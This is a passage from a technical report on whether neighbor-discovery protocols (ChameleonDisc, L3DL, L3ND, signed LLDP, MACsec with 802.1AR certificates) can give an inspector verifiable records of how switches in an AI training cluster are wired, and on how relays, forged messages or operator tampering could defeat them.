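Chen and colleagues proposed a defense in September 2026 against all four kinds of false link. They argue that LLDP messages are easy to misdirect because they are easy to recognize. A central controller does not need recognizable messages, since it can remember which port it used for each one. Their system, ChameleonDisc, uses three kinds of probe:

- Ordinary LLDP messages serve as bait.
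- Messages with random addresses and a random packet type give an attacker nothing fixed to look for. Only the controller can match each one to the port where it started.
- Probes that resemble common address-lookup traffic check any change that the first two kinds report.

The controller accepts a changed link only if the random message and the lookup probe agree. If the LLDP message disagrees with them, the controller also reports an attack.

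The random messages are hard to intercept by guessing. There are 65,260 available packet types, and the analysis assumes that an attacker can add rules for 100 of them without being noticed. The chance of catching one message is therefore *P* = 100 / 65,260, or about 0.15 percent. The controller requires three consistent results, so the attacker must guess correctly three times in a row. This takes an average of 1/*P*³ + 1/*P*² + 1/*P* rounds, or about 278 million, which would last 44 years at five seconds per round.

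The team added ChameleonDisc to OpenDaylight and tested it on an emulated network with 50 switches and 252 links. In 100 relay attacks, the controller took a median of 4.06 seconds to settle on the correct map. Average processor use rose from 33.6 to 46.6 percent of one core. On a network with 120 switches and 816 links, less frequent probes reduced the load but slowed detection.

| Interval between probes | Median time to detect a relay | Average processor use |
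|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 4.3 seconds | 105 percent of one core |
| 15 seconds | 11.8 seconds | 78 percent of one core |

These results depend on the assumption that a malicious switch may misdirect discovery messages but must leave ordinary traffic alone, because outages would reveal it. A switch hidden in the middle of the cable between leaf-07 and spine-01 can forward all three kinds of probe along with all other traffic, without causing an outage. The probes would then give the same result, and ChameleonDisc would accept the link as direct.

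### What carries over to AI networks

The relay result applies fully to AI networks, because it does not depend on who writes the discovery message. Forged messages are also a problem in these networks, since ordinary LLDP has no keyed code to stop them. Replayed messages are a problem too, because an LLDP frame has no timestamp and a saved copy can look the same as a new one.

Marionette depends much more on the central-controller design. Chen and colleagues rate its success as zero against the SDN framework ForCES. In ForCES, as in most AI networks, the switches exchange their own LLDP messages and the controller collects the results. Changing a forwarding rule would not normally affect a message that the switch's own LLDP program receives. But an operator could turn a switch into a relay by modifying it to forward LLDP messages instead of receiving them.

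ChameleonDisc would be difficult to adapt to AI clusters. It needs a controller that sends and receives every probe, and switches that return unknown packets to that controller. The team says its random messages do not work in networks where the controller installs all the forwarding rules in advance. Switches in AI clusters usually calculate their own routes or load fixed ones, so they would not normally send unknown packets to a controller either.

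The defenses also protect the controller from other people's machines, and most of them work only if the controller has not been tampered with. The operator of an AI cluster could turn off TopoGuard, remove its alarms from the log or edit the finished map. An inspector could use any of these checks as evidence only if they ran in the switch ports or other hardware that the operator cannot change.

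## L3DL, L3ND and signed LLDP: attempts to authenticate neighbor discovery

TopoGuard's keyed code works because one controller both writes and checks every discovery message. In an AI cluster, each switch normally writes its own messages, so its neighbor needs another way to check who wrote them. Engineers at two standards bodies have proposed three methods. L3DL is a new discovery protocol with signed messages, L3ND is a later design that relies on an encrypted session instead, and signed LLDP adds a signature to ordinary LLDP messages.

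By July 2026, none of the three designs had become a standard. They also would not give an inspector signed link records, because none has a switch sign a statement that names both ends of a link.

### A second discovery protocol, and the IEEE's objection

BGP-SPF, the routing protocol that gives every switch the same list of links, can rely on another protocol to find neighbors. LSVR, the IETF working group that developed BGP-SPF, adopted Layer-3 Discovery and Liveness (L3DL) for this purpose around 2019 (Patel and Lindem, *IETF 125 LSVR L3DL and L3ND*, 2026).

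*Layer-3 Discovery and Liveness* (Bush, Austein and colleagues, 2025) describes L3DL, a protocol for data centers with about 10,000 switches. Neighboring switches use it to exchange their IP addresses and detect when the link between them fails. A leaf switch may have thousands of address ranges to announce, so L3DL sends only the changes, whereas LLDP repeats everything at regular intervals.

The team also wanted switches to authenticate each other. They write that many operators have "a strange belief that physical walls and firewalls provide sufficient security". They point out that wiring mistakes are very common and that someone could plug a compromised laptop into a switch.

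IEEE 802.1, which maintains LLDP, did not want a second discovery protocol. Its first reply to the IETF group, *Liaison response to IETF LSVR WG Work on LSoE* (2019), concerned an early design called Link State over Ethernet (LSoE). In 2021 IEEE 802.1 completed an extension that lets LLDP announcements span multiple frames, partly to meet the IETF group's needs. The IETF group still continued with L3DL, and by March 2025 it had added a discovery protocol to its official list of tasks, according to IETF (2025) minutes.

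On March 14, 2025, IEEE 802.1 objected to L3DL in its *Liaison to IETF LSVR work group on l3dl (Layer-3 Discovery and Liveness)* (2025). It argued that extended LLDP can carry all the information L3DL would exchange. It called multiple discovery protocols undesirable for the industry and asked for new ones to be compatible with LLDP. For security, it referred to its existing standards for encrypting links and identifying devices. The IETF's record of the statement lists July 27, 2025 as IEEE 802.1's deadline for action.

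The disagreement about security matters more to an inspector than the duplication. L3DL would have switches sign individual messages, and someone else could check those signatures later. The IEEE's approach protects the link but leaves the LLDP messages unsigned.

### How L3DL signs its messages

On the cable between port 33 of leaf-07 and port 13 of spine-01, an L3DL session starts as follows:

1. Each switch sends a HELLO message. It has no content and no signature, because the switches have not yet exchanged keys.
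2. Leaf-07 sends an OPEN message. This contains an identifier for leaf-07 and its port, a public key, and a signature made with the matching private key.
3. Spine-01 uses the public key in the message to check the signature. It then stores the key for the rest of the session and acknowledges the message.
4. Spine-01 sends its own OPEN message, and leaf-07 checks it in the same way.
5. The switches announce their IP addresses, and each checks the other's announcements with the stored key.

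The signature check in step 3 shows only that the sender has the private key that matches the public key it sent. Any device can generate such a key pair. L3DL therefore has two methods for deciding whether to trust the key.

With trust on first use, which Bush and colleagues say is nicknamed "Married On First Date", spine-01 accepts whatever key arrives first. If a key from a stranger's laptop arrives before leaf-07's, spine-01 will trust the laptop. The method still lets spine-01 confirm that later messages come from the same device as the first.

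In the second method, the network's operator signs each switch's public key with the private key of its own trust anchor, and this signature is the switch's certificate. Spine-01 uses the trust anchor's public key to check the certificate before it checks the OPEN message. If either check fails, the session does not start.

An L3DL certificate is simpler than a website's. It is only a signature over a public key, with no device name, port or expiry date. It shows that the key belongs to an authorized switch, but not which one. Leaf-08 could therefore put leaf-07's identifier in an OPEN message, sign it with its own certified key and pass the check. An operator could prevent this by listing which certificates each port may accept, but would then have to update the list whenever a switch changed its key.

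The operator also decides whether to require certificates, allow trust on first use or turn signing off, so an inspector would have to check this setting. Even with certificates, the inspector would need an independent list of the switches and their keys, because the operator could certify keys for switches that do not exist.

Once a session is running, the switches can send each other "keepalive" messages. By default, a switch that receives nothing for 30 seconds treats the link as down. Switches may leave the keepalives unsigned to save computation, and Bush and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker on the path could then make a dead session look alive. A signed OPEN message is therefore evidence that a session began, but not that the cable is still in place.

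### Changing a key during a session

If leaf-07 announced a new key in a new OPEN message, spine-01 might treat it as a restart and withdraw all the addresses it learned from leaf-07. L3DL has a NEWKEY message to avoid this. Leaf-07 generates a new key pair and, if the network uses certificates, gets one for the new public key. It then sends the public key and any certificate in a NEWKEY message, which it signs with the old private key.

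Spine-01 checks this signature with the old public key and then starts using the new one. It accepts signatures from either key for 30 seconds by default, because a switch that uses one key for all its links may need time to inform every neighbor.

An inspector with a complete recording could follow these messages from each key to the next. If the NEWKEY message were missing, the inspector could not use the old key to check anything leaf-07 signed afterward, and would need separate evidence that the new key belonged to leaf-07.

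### Each signature covers only one end of the link

An L3DL OPEN message contains its sender's identifier but has no field for the neighbor's. The full form of the identifier has 8 bytes for the device and 4 for the port. The acknowledgment contains the type of message received and any error codes, but it doesn't identify the switch that sent that message.

An inspector could collect 2,048 signed OPEN messages from the example network, one from the leaf port and one from the spine port of each of the 1,024 cables between switches. The identifiers in these messages would not show which leaf port connects to which spine port, so they would fit any of the 1,024 factorial ways to pair the ports, a number with more than 2,600 digits. The same identifiers would fit both a single cluster of 1,024 GPUs and two separate clusters of 512.

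The IP addresses that the switches announce later hint at which ports are connected, because the two ends of a link normally have addresses in the same small range. But the operator assigns the addresses, so it could give matching ones to two ports that aren't connected to each other and have the switches sign them.

Spine-01 has information about both ends of the link. Its software can store leaf-07's identifier with the number of the spine-01 port where the message arrived. L3DL passes this record to BGP-SPF, which does not sign it.

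Adding the identifiers of both ports to the acknowledgment would produce a signed link record. Spine-01's signature would then cover a statement that its port 13 received an OPEN message from port 33 of leaf-07. With 12-byte identifiers, this would add only 24 bytes. RIFT already has room for similar information in its signed node records. The signed link record would still not rule out a relay.

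The inspector would also need to know when leaf-07 signed its message, because a year-old message would still have a valid signature. Each OPEN message contains a nonce that helps the neighbor recognize duplicates, but leaf-07 chooses the nonce, so it doesn't establish when the message was signed.

An L3DL OPEN message can include up to 255 "attributes", each a single byte whose meaning the operator defines. An inspector could choose a random 16-byte number and ask the operator to put it in the attributes of every switch. The switches would then have to send new OPEN messages, preferably resuming their existing sessions so that their neighbors did not withdraw any addresses. The signatures on these messages would show that the switches had signed them after the inspector chose the number.

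### What the security review found

Eleven days after the IEEE's objection, L3DL received a critical review from the IETF's security directorate, which examines drafts before publication. Smyslov's *Secdir last call review of draft-ietf-lsvr-l3dl-14* describes the available protection as a choice between "none" and "bare", and concludes that this might be enough in a closed data center run by one operator, but not on a wider network.

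Bush and colleagues published version 15 on April 30, 2025. It resolved some of the problems.

| Problem in version 14 | What version 15 contains |
|---|---|
| The text mentioned a certificate in the OPEN message, but the message format had no field for one | The operator supplies certificates separately |
| An attacker might take over a session protected by a certificate by sending an OPEN message that relied on trust on first use | A message that resumes a session must use the same method as before or a stronger one |
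| The draft did not explain how to replace the trust anchor | A pointer to another standard that "may be applicable" |
| The draft relied on a separate, expired document about signing, which it had itself replaced | The same reference |

The first change made recordings less useful as evidence. Bush's *Layer-3 Discovery and Liveness Signing* (2024), which had been merged into L3DL, put the certificate inside the OPEN message. Anyone with a copy of the message and the trust anchor's public key could have checked both signatures. Under version 15, an inspector also needs to get the certificate from the operator. NEWKEY messages still include a certificate, so a recording of a key change would be easier to check than a recording of the original session.

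The protection against takeovers also has a gap. The new rule covers messages that resume a session, but an attacker could instead send an OPEN message that starts a new one. A switch configured to require certificates would reject the message, but one that also allows trust on first use might accept it and discard what it had learned from the real neighbor.

Smyslov's criticism of the trust anchor also matters to an inspector. If the only trust anchor is permanent, anyone who steals its private key can certify false switches, and the operator has no standard way to replace the anchor. An inspector could then rely on an old certificate only with separate proof that it predates the theft.

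### The signature that disappeared from the LLDP proposal

While L3DL was under review, supporters of LLDP prepared a competing proposal for the same IETF group. An early version included signatures, but they were removed within a week.

In slides dated April 22, 2025, Bottorff sketched a TLV for signing LLDP messages, with one field for the signature type and another for the signature. The sketch was unfinished and appeared on a backup slide after the end of the talk. The TLV was numbered 10 in the text and 6 in the drawing.

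Three days later, *IEEE Std 802.1AB LLDP for IETF LSVR Neighbor Discovery and Configuration* (Bottorff and Congdon, 2025) listed five TLVs for the proposal, four that announce addresses and one that helps set up BGP. It marked numbers 6 and above as reserved, including both numbers from the slide. Its table of contents had no section on security.

On April 28, Bottorff presented revised slides that dropped the signature TLV and added a recommendation for MACsec, the IEEE's standard for protecting a single link. The IETF group compared L3DL and LLDP at a meeting on May 6, according to IETF slides. The security section of the Bottorff and Congdon draft of July 22 was empty.

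The revised slides do not explain the change. A likely reason is that IEEE 802.1 had already recommended its own security standards in March, so a signature inside LLDP would have duplicated them. Bottorff had also left authentication to a separate project in an earlier proposal for extending LLDP. Protecting the link may well be enough for an operator that only wants to keep intruders off the network. But the revised proposal dropped the signature, which would have let a message serve as evidence after it left the link.

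The abandoned TLV would have had the same main weakness as L3DL. An ordinary LLDP message contains the sender's chassis ID and port ID but not the neighbor's, so a signature over it would cover only one end of the link. The message also has no date, so leaf-07 could send the same signed message for years if nothing else in it changed.

Announcements that fill several frames would have had weaker protection. The signature on the first frame would also cover digests of the other frames, but these digests are so short that a forger could quickly find a different frame with the same digest. Fixing this would require longer digests or a signature on every frame.

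Reviving the idea would not require permission from either standards body, because LLDP lets any organization define its own TLVs. A switch maker or an inspection agency could publish a format for signed link records, and switches that did not support it would ignore it. It would be harder to persuade switch makers to implement the format and operators to turn it on.

### The turn to L3ND, and a poll that nobody answered

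L3DL sends messages directly in Ethernet frames, so it also needed a new frame type and a new multicast address (an address that reaches a group of devices) from the IEEE, whose 802.1 group opposed the protocol. Version 15 expired on November 2, 2025, according to the document history of the IETF's *Layer-3 Discovery and Liveness* (2025).

On March 19, 2026, Patel and Lindem told the working group that the current direction was Layer-3 Neighbor Discovery (L3ND) and that they would ask the group to adopt it in place of L3DL. L3ND dates from around 2022. It runs over IP, so it needs no new Ethernet address.

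In April 2026, the working group's leaders asked members which discovery protocol, if any, they wanted to pursue, and nobody replied. In slides for a meeting on July 24, 2026, the organizers concluded that the group had no interest in this work and listed L3DL as a dead document (IETF, 2026). They had drafted a reply to the IEEE's objection and planned to send it after the meeting, a year after it was due.

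The silence means that the IETF group most directly concerned with neighbor discovery in data centers was no longer working on a signed version. It doesn't show that operators oppose authentication, because there is little evidence that any AI cluster uses BGP-SPF, so few people may have needed a discovery protocol for it.

L3ND is still active as its authors' own proposal, without the group's backing. They updated it on July 5, 2026, and that version expires on January 6, 2027. The July 2025 version of the LLDP proposal was due to expire in January 2026.

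### L3ND requires a certificate from only one end

In the July 2026 version, Bush, Housley and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-3 Neighbor Discovery*, leave security to TLS, the protocol that protects most websites. Suppose leaf-07 has a lower IP address than spine-01 on the cable between them. The switches then connect as follows:

1. Leaf-07 sends a HELLO message that specifies the type of connection and the port number where it accepts connections.
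2. Spine-01 opens the connection, because the switch with the higher address must act as the client. Leaf-07 acts as the server.
3. If the switches use TLS, leaf-07 presents a certificate, and they agree on temporary keys.
4. The switches exchange OPEN messages and addresses over the connection.

TLS is optional. The HELLO message can announce a connection without TLS, TLS with a self-signed certificate, or TLS with a certificate from an authority the operator has chosen. In the last case, the certificate may also contain the server's IP address. Bush and colleagues strongly recommend certificates from an authority both switches trust.

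The draft's certificate options all concern the server, and it mentions no certificate for the client. TLS allows a server to request one, so a manufacturer could add this check, but a switch could comply with L3ND without it. If no manufacturer added it, only 1,024 of the 2,048 switch ports on links between switches would present a certificate.

A device posing as spine-01 could exploit this by choosing an address higher than leaf-07's, which would make it the client. L3ND also has a flag for devices that act only as clients. Leaf-07 would then present its certificate and set up an encrypted connection without verifying the other device's identity. Requiring certificates from both ends would prevent this if each switch also checked the name or address in the certificate against the neighbor it expected.

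L3ND also checks a hop counter to reject messages that have passed through a router. An ordinary Ethernet switch hidden in the cable would pass this check, as it would pass RIFT's, and could forward the encrypted connection without being able to read it. Bush and colleagues' claim that the check leaves "no middle on which a monkey in the middle might stand" therefore applies to routers but not to switches.

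### Why an authenticated session leaves no transferable evidence

L3DL puts a public key in the OPEN message and a signature on each message that needs protection. L3ND, according to its specification, has "no verifiable keys in the PDUs" (its messages). This makes the protocol simpler but removes the part an inspector could have used.

TLS protects the messages with temporary keys that only the two ends hold. When spine-01 receives a message with a valid authentication code, it can verify that leaf-07 sent it, because only leaf-07 and spine-01 have the keys and spine-01 did not write the message. An inspector who later receives a recording and the keys cannot verify this, because spine-01 has the keys needed to write both sides of the conversation. The operator controls both switches, so it could produce a convincing recording of a session that never took place.

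Leaf-07 normally makes one signature that others can check. It signs part of the opening exchange, including a random number from each end, to prove that it holds the key in its certificate. If spine-01 saved this exchange, it could show the signature to an inspector. But the signature would not be a link record, because it does not cover the L3ND messages that follow or identify port 33 of leaf-07 or port 13 of spine-01.

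Certificates from both ends would not solve this problem. The client would also sign the opening exchange, which would show that two keys took part in the same session, but the switches could have held that session over any network path. The later L3ND messages would still be unsigned.

An inspector could take part in a session instead of relying on a recording, for example by connecting a computer to port 33 of leaf-07 and checking the certificate directly. But the computer would have to replace spine-01 on that port, so the inspector would learn nothing about the cable that had been there before.

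### The size and number of signatures

A signed link record would have to fit into the messages that switches already exchange. An organization-defined LLDP TLV can hold 507 bytes, and an ordinary Ethernet frame can carry 1,500. Two widely used types of signature fit easily, but ML-DSA-44, a newer type designed to resist attacks by quantum computers, is too large for either.

The table's last column assumes that each of the 4,096 link ends in the example network signs one message every 30 seconds, LLDP's default interval, and that an inspector keeps every signature.

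| Signature | Size | Share of a 507-byte TLV | Fits in one 1,500-byte frame? | Signatures collected per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elliptic-curve (256-bit) | 64 bytes | 13 percent | Yes | 0.75 GB |
| RSA-2048 | 256 bytes | 50 percent | Yes | 3.0 GB |
| ML-DSA-44 | 2,420 bytes | Needs five TLVs | No, needs at least two | 28.5 GB |

None of these amounts would burden the network. Even with ML-DSA-44, the signatures would add only about 2.6 Mbit/s across the entire fabric.

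The format is a bigger problem. With extended LLDP, a switch could put an ML-DSA-44 signature in two further frames, but the first frame has to contain a digest of each of them. If the signature covered the whole first frame, the switch would need these digests before it could calculate the signature, but it couldn't calculate them until it had the signature. The designers would have to leave the digests out of the signed data. Each new signature would also change the further frames, so the neighbor would have to request them again every 30 seconds.

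L3DL handles large signatures better than LLDP because it can divide any message among several frames. An OPEN message with an RSA-2048 key and signature would take about 550 bytes. With ML-DSA-44, whose public key alone is 1,312 bytes, it would take about 3,800 bytes, or three frames. L3DL also needs fewer signatures, since a switch signs mainly when a session starts or an address changes.

Using LLDP, a switch with 64 ports would send 64 messages every 30 seconds, or about two a second. It could reuse an old signature if the message hadn't changed, but an inspector who wanted proof that the record was recent would need a new signature over a date or random number. The switch would also have to check about two signatures a second from its neighbors.

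A switch's main processor could easily sign messages at this rate, but the operator controls it, so signatures made with a key stored there would be weak evidence. A separate security chip would protect the key better but is usually much slower. If the chip took 0.2 seconds per signature, two signatures a second would occupy it about 40 percent of the time. After a restart, LLDP sends four messages from each port in quick succession, and signing all 256 would take the chip about 51 seconds.

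The switch could avoid this backlog by signing one list of all its neighbors instead of a separate message for each port. As with RIFT's node records, the operator could not then remove a link from the list without invalidating the signature. One signature every 30 seconds would cover all 64 ports, and the switch could send the list to the inspector without fitting it into LLDP messages.

Any such format should also let operators change the signature algorithm. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) gave a recent reason in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They reported that each company, while testing unreleased models, found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but that these do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which include ML-DSA. L3DL's NEWKEY message can introduce a new algorithm along with a new key, and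 Bottorff's abandoned TLV had a field for the signature type. But a NEWKEY message is signed with the old key, so operators would have to change algorithms before anyone could forge the old signatures. Switches would also have to reject later requests to return to the weaker algorithm.

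## MACsec and device certificates: authenticating the link itself

In its 2025 objection to L3DL, IEEE 802.1 named three standards that already provide encryption and authentication on a link. 802.1AR gives each device a certificate, 802.1X lets the device use that certificate to identify itself to its neighbor, and 802.1AE (MACsec) protects the frames they exchange. Together, they can give two switches far better evidence than LLDP of what is at the other end of a link. But they leave an inspector almost nothing to check, because MACsec relies on keys that both switches share.

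### From a factory certificate to a protected frame

Suppose a technician connects port 33 of leaf-07 to port 13 of spine-01, and both switches use certificates from their manufacturers. The three standards then work as one sequence:

1. At the factory, the manufacturer installed a private key in each switch, along with a certificate that ties the matching public key to that device (802.1AR).
2. When the link comes up, both ports drop everything except authentication and key-agreement messages.
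3. The switches exchange certificates, and each signs part of the exchange to prove that it has the private key. This leaves them with a shared secret (802.1X).
4. The switches elect one of themselves as key server, which generates an encryption key and sends it to the other (also 802.1X).
5. The sending port adds a packet number and a check value to each frame and usually encrypts the contents. The receiving port discards any frame whose check value is wrong (802.1AE).

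The exchange in step 3 normally uses a version of TLS, according to manuals.plus' copy of a Cisco manual, *IE3x00 MACsec and the MACsec Key Agreement Protocol*. Arista notes that a port belongs to no topology until step 4 is complete.

MACsec can also run without certificates. Cisco's *Configuring MACsec Encryption* offers a choice between certificates and a pre-shared key, which Extreme Networks' *MACsec Overview* says an administrator enters at both ends of the link. With a pre-shared key, Leaf-07 can confirm only that its neighbor has the same key. If each of the 1,024 cables between switches in the example network had its own key, swapped plugs would stop the sessions from starting, but if the whole fabric shared one key, the sessions would still start and the mistake would not show. An inspector who learns that a link uses MACsec should therefore ask how the switches authenticated each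 other.

### Factory certificates and local certificates

IEEE (2018) defines two kinds of certificate in 802.1AR. The manufacturer supplies the factory certificate. The operator can add a local certificate, signed by its own certificate authority, and disable the factory one. An inspector would want the factory certificate, because the operator could issue a local certificate to any device under any name.

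Factory certificates have weaknesses too. IEEE recommends but does not require that they contain a serial number. There is no global trust anchor, so an inspector of a mixed cluster would need a public key from each manufacturer. The inspector should get these keys directly from the manufacturers, since the operator can edit the list of trusted manufacturers on its own network. Manufacturers also don't have to publish a list of revoked certificates.

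Someone who extracts a switch's private key can clone the switch, and the clone might use a different name. IEEE suggests recording the public keys of devices that have joined the network, so that a clone can't join later. An inspector could check the 48 switches in the example network for duplicate public keys.

A factory key is also hard to replace. The 2018 standard has operations for adding and deleting local keys, but none for installing a new factory key. If attackers learned to forge the type of signature used in the factory certificates, the operator could issue local certificates with a newer type of signature, but an inspector would have less reason to trust them. IEEE 802's *802.1 PARs and CSDs for November consideration* (2025) lists a proposal to add the quantum-resistant ML-DSA signature to 802.1AR. The addition would mainly help with future switches.

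### LLDP inside or outside the protection

In the MACsec standard, IEEE (2018) recommends sending LLDP messages through the protected service, but operators can exempt them from MACsec encryption. Lau (2018) describes an Arista setting that does this, and McGovern (2020), in *EX4300*, quotes an equivalent Juniper command. An operator might want this so that technicians can still identify a neighbor when the encrypted session fails.

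| Configuration | What happens to LLDP frames | What a hidden device without the key could do |
|---|---|---|
| MACsec required, LLDP inside | The ports exchange them only after the session starts | Drop or delay them |
| MACsec required, LLDP outside | The ports send them unprotected, while MACsec protects the data | Forge names or erase link records |
| Unprotected traffic also allowed | The ports may accept them with or without protection | Forge names, and perhaps add data traffic |

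If LLDP messages travel outside MACsec, a hidden device could make spine-01 appear on the map as spine-05 while leaf-07 exchanged encrypted data with the real spine-01. The switch could catch this only if its software compared the name in the LLDP message with the one in the certificate. A standard link record has no field for whether the LLDP message arrived through MACsec, so an inspector would have to check each port's settings.

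Some switches delay LLDP even without MACsec. According to Nokia's *Layer 2 control protocol interaction with authentication methods*, a port that uses 802.1X blocks LLDP until the neighbor has authenticated. A link record from such a port is evidence that some device authenticated, but the name in the record could still be false.

MACsec protects a frame in transit but does not check whether its contents are true. If the operator configured spine-01 to announce itself as spine-05, MACsec would deliver the false name intact.

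### What the two ends can rely on

Each sender has an 8-byte channel identifier, made up of a hardware address and a port identifier. Each end of the link therefore has an identifier for the other's port, although the port number in it may not match the label on the switch.

| Claim | Can spine-01 rely on it? | Could an inspector check it later? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaf-07 sent this frame | Yes, if only these two switches have the key | No |
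| Nobody altered the frame | Yes, under the same condition | No |
| The neighbor has a particular factory certificate | Yes, if spine-01 required and checked it | Perhaps, from a saved copy of the opening exchange |
| A single cable joins the two ports | No | No |
| The LLDP message is true | No | No |

### A hidden switch with and without the key

Seaman, who edits the MACsec standard, explains that two ports can run MACsec if each receives the other's key-agreement messages and protected frames. By default, the key-agreement messages use an address that ordinary switches do not forward. But a hidden switch can be modified to forward them, and Juniper lets administrators change the address so that sessions can cross a telecom provider's equipment. IEEE deliberately supports this use, in which a provider network looks like one link to the devices at its edges.

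MACsec also does not detect the hidden switch from the delay it adds. The usual limit on a frame's lifetime is about two seconds, four million times the half microsecond that the switch might add. MACsec's designers considered adding timestamps to limit delay more tightly but decided the benefit was too small.

However, MACsec greatly limits what the hidden switch can do. On an unprotected cable, it could connect other GPUs to both leaf-07 and spine-01. If both ports require MACsec and the hidden switch doesn't have the key, the ports will discard any frames it adds. It can still drop frames, count them and read their addresses, but it can't bring other GPUs into the cluster through those ports. Signed LLDP messages would not provide this protection, because they would leave the data traffic unauthenticated.

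This works against an intruder, but an operator could give the hidden switch valid credentials. If the link uses a pre-shared key, an administrator could enter it in the hidden switch, which would then run a separate session with each neighbor and add traffic between them. If the link uses certificates, the operator could issue the hidden switch a local certificate. Modified software on leaf-07 might also copy the session key before passing it to the port hardware. To prevent all of this, the switches would have to accept only factory certificates on an agreed list and keep their session keys out of the operator's reach.

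The certificate might belong to a separate encryption box rather than to the switch. IEEE defines such boxes, which have two ports and can sit between a switch and the cable. If leaf-07 used one, the certificate would identify the box, and the operator could replace the switch behind it without ending the MACsec session.

### Why an outsider cannot check a protected frame

MACsec normally uses one key for both directions of a link, so even an inspector with the key could not tell which of the two switches had created a saved frame. L3ND's encrypted sessions have the same weakness.

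IEEE says MACsec does not support non-repudiation, which would stop a sender from plausibly denying that it sent a message. If three or more devices share a key, even the receiver can't tell which of the others sent a frame. *MAC Data Security* (Seaman, 2026), a newer proposal, also bases proof of origin on possession of the key.

An outsider can check the signatures in step 3's certificate exchange, but as in L3ND, the signatures do not identify the two switch ports or cover the messages that follow. In many 802.1X networks, the neighbor forwards the exchange to a central authentication server, which checks the certificate. The record of which certificate appeared on which port then depends partly on a server that the operator runs.

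### What a switch would have to sign

The missing piece is a signed statement from leaf-07 of which certificate it saw on which port. Leaf-07 could sign one list for all 64 ports, with the following information about each:

| Item | Value for port 33 of leaf-07 | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Port number | 33 | 2 bytes |
| Its own channel identifier | Hardware address and port identifier of leaf-07's port | 8 bytes |
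| Hash of the neighbor's certificate | Hash of spine-01's factory certificate | 32 bytes |
| The neighbor's channel identifier | Hardware address and port identifier of spine-01's port | 8 bytes |
| Settings | MACsec required, LLDP inside | 1 byte |

Spine-01 would sign the same two channel identifiers in the opposite order, so an inspector could match the two ends. This is impossible with L3DL's signed OPEN messages alone.

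Each list would also need a hash of the signing switch's certificate and a random number from the inspector, which together add 48 bytes. The 48 lists would total about 162 kilobytes with 64-byte elliptic-curve signatures, or 275 kilobytes with ML-DSA-44. They would cover 3,072 of the example network's 4,096 link ends, and the servers' network cards would have to sign for the other 1,024.

The switches should repeat the certificate exchange when the inspector asks for the lists. IEEE notes that a secure channel may need to last for many years, so leaf-07 might otherwise sign a statement about a certificate it last received long ago. Leaf-07 would also have to either check the certificate or get a signed result of that check from the authentication server.

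The hardest part is making sure that the list is true. 802.1AR requires a device to keep its private key secret and forbids remote access to the signing function. But the protected hardware signs the data that the switch's software gives it, and it cannot independently check what is plugged into port 33. An administrator who could replace that software might get a valid signature on a false list. The switch would therefore also have to attest to the software that checked the certificate and wrote the list.

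### Hardware support and cost

MACsec is practical in an AI cluster only if the ports can encrypt at full speed. Broadcom's Jericho4 chip can do this on every port, according to Data Center News (2025). It can also combine four 800 Gbit/s links into one 3.2 Tbit/s port. Arista and Cisco document MACsec for some of their switches, but the models used in AI clusters may not all run it at full speed. Encrypting traffic on the 1,024 server cables would also require MACsec in the network cards, whether from NVIDIA or another company.

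High speeds also require a newer form of MACsec. The original allows about 4.3 billion frames per key, and IEEE calculates that the smallest frames could use these up in about five minutes at 10 Gbit/s. At 400 Gbit/s they would run out in about seven seconds, but the standard is designed for keys to change no more than once every ten seconds. A longer packet number, which IEEE 802.1's *802.1AE* dates to a 2013 amendment, removes this problem.

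MACsec adds up to 32 bytes to each frame, a 16-byte tag and a 16-byte check value, according to C-Pointers' *MACsec 802.1ae*. The relative overhead depends on the frame's size.

| Frame | Space on the cable without MACsec | With MACsec | Loss of maximum frame rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest Ethernet frame | 84 bytes | 116 bytes | 28 percent |
| Frame with 1,500 bytes of data | 1,538 bytes | 1,570 bytes | 2.0 percent |
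| RoCE frame with 4,096 bytes of data | 4,178 bytes | 4,210 bytes | 0.8 percent |

All About Circuits reports that encryption on Jericho4 has no performance penalty. This can be true of the chip's processing speed, but the bytes MACsec adds to each frame still use bandwidth. For large RoCE transfers at 400 Gbit/s, they would use about 3 Gbit/s.

The extra bytes take less than a nanosecond to send at that speed, so most of the delay would come from the encryption hardware. MACsec protects each cable separately, and a message that crosses a spine uses four cables. If encrypting and decrypting took 100 nanoseconds per cable, the message would take 400 nanoseconds longer, which is about 6 percent of the 6.54 microseconds that Araujo and colleagues measured for such a message on an NVIDIA cluster.

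MACsec would probably use little power. Even at one watt for each of the 4,096 link ends, it would use about 4 kilowatts. The 1,024 GPUs alone could use 717 kilowatts if they were H100s running at 700 watts each.

Licenses may add to the cost. According to Arista's guide, each switch that uses MACsec needs its own license code, which is tied to the switch's serial number. Arista's license records could help an inspector identify switches, but a license does not show that the operator turned MACsec on.

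### Inside the cluster or only between buildings

The evidence suggests that operators use MACsec mainly on links that leave a building. Data Center News and All About Circuits both describe Jericho4's encryption as protection for traffic between facilities, although the chip supports it on every port. Common Criteria's *PP-Module for MACsec Ethernet Encryption*, part of an international scheme for certifying security products, describes using MACsec across an untrusted link between two protected networks and across a telecom provider's network. None of these sources reports how many AI clusters use MACsec internally.

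An operator that wants encryption inside a cluster may prefer Ultra Ethernet's encryption to MACsec, because it protects data from one network card to another. With MACsec, each switch decrypts the data and encrypts it again, so the operator has to trust every switch on the path. With only Ultra Ethernet's encryption, though, the switches would not authenticate one another.

MACsec on the links between buildings could make an inspector's work harder, because an inspector who recorded traffic at the boundary could not read the contents without the keys. The number, size and addresses of the frames would normally remain visible, but a 2023 amendment to MACsec can help hide these too.

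### Whether the existing standards are enough

IEEE 802.1 agrees with Bush and colleagues that physical walls are not enough, though the two groups differ over the remedy. IEEE 802.1 writes on its MACsec page that it is "usually not practical to secure an entire network against physical access". Its *802.1AR* likewise gives incomplete physical security as a reason for device certificates.

An operator worried about intruders has more reason to choose IEEE 802.1 than L3DL. If ports require certificates, a stranger's laptop can't join the network. MACsec also protects the training data on the cable, whereas L3DL signs only its own messages and would leave that data exposed.

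The existing standards can also help with the wiring mistakes that worry Bush and colleagues. Suppose the operator has bundled the two cables between leaf-07 and spine-01 into one logical link, and a technician plugs one of them into spine-02 by mistake. IEEE notes that authentication can reveal that the cables lead to different devices. But to catch the same mistake with a single cable, leaf-07 would have to check the certificate against a wiring plan, because spine-02 is also an authorized switch.

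These benefits depend on the operator turning MACsec on, requiring certificates, rejecting unprotected frames and keeping LLDP inside the protection. L3DL would not have removed this dependence, because it also lets operators turn signing off.

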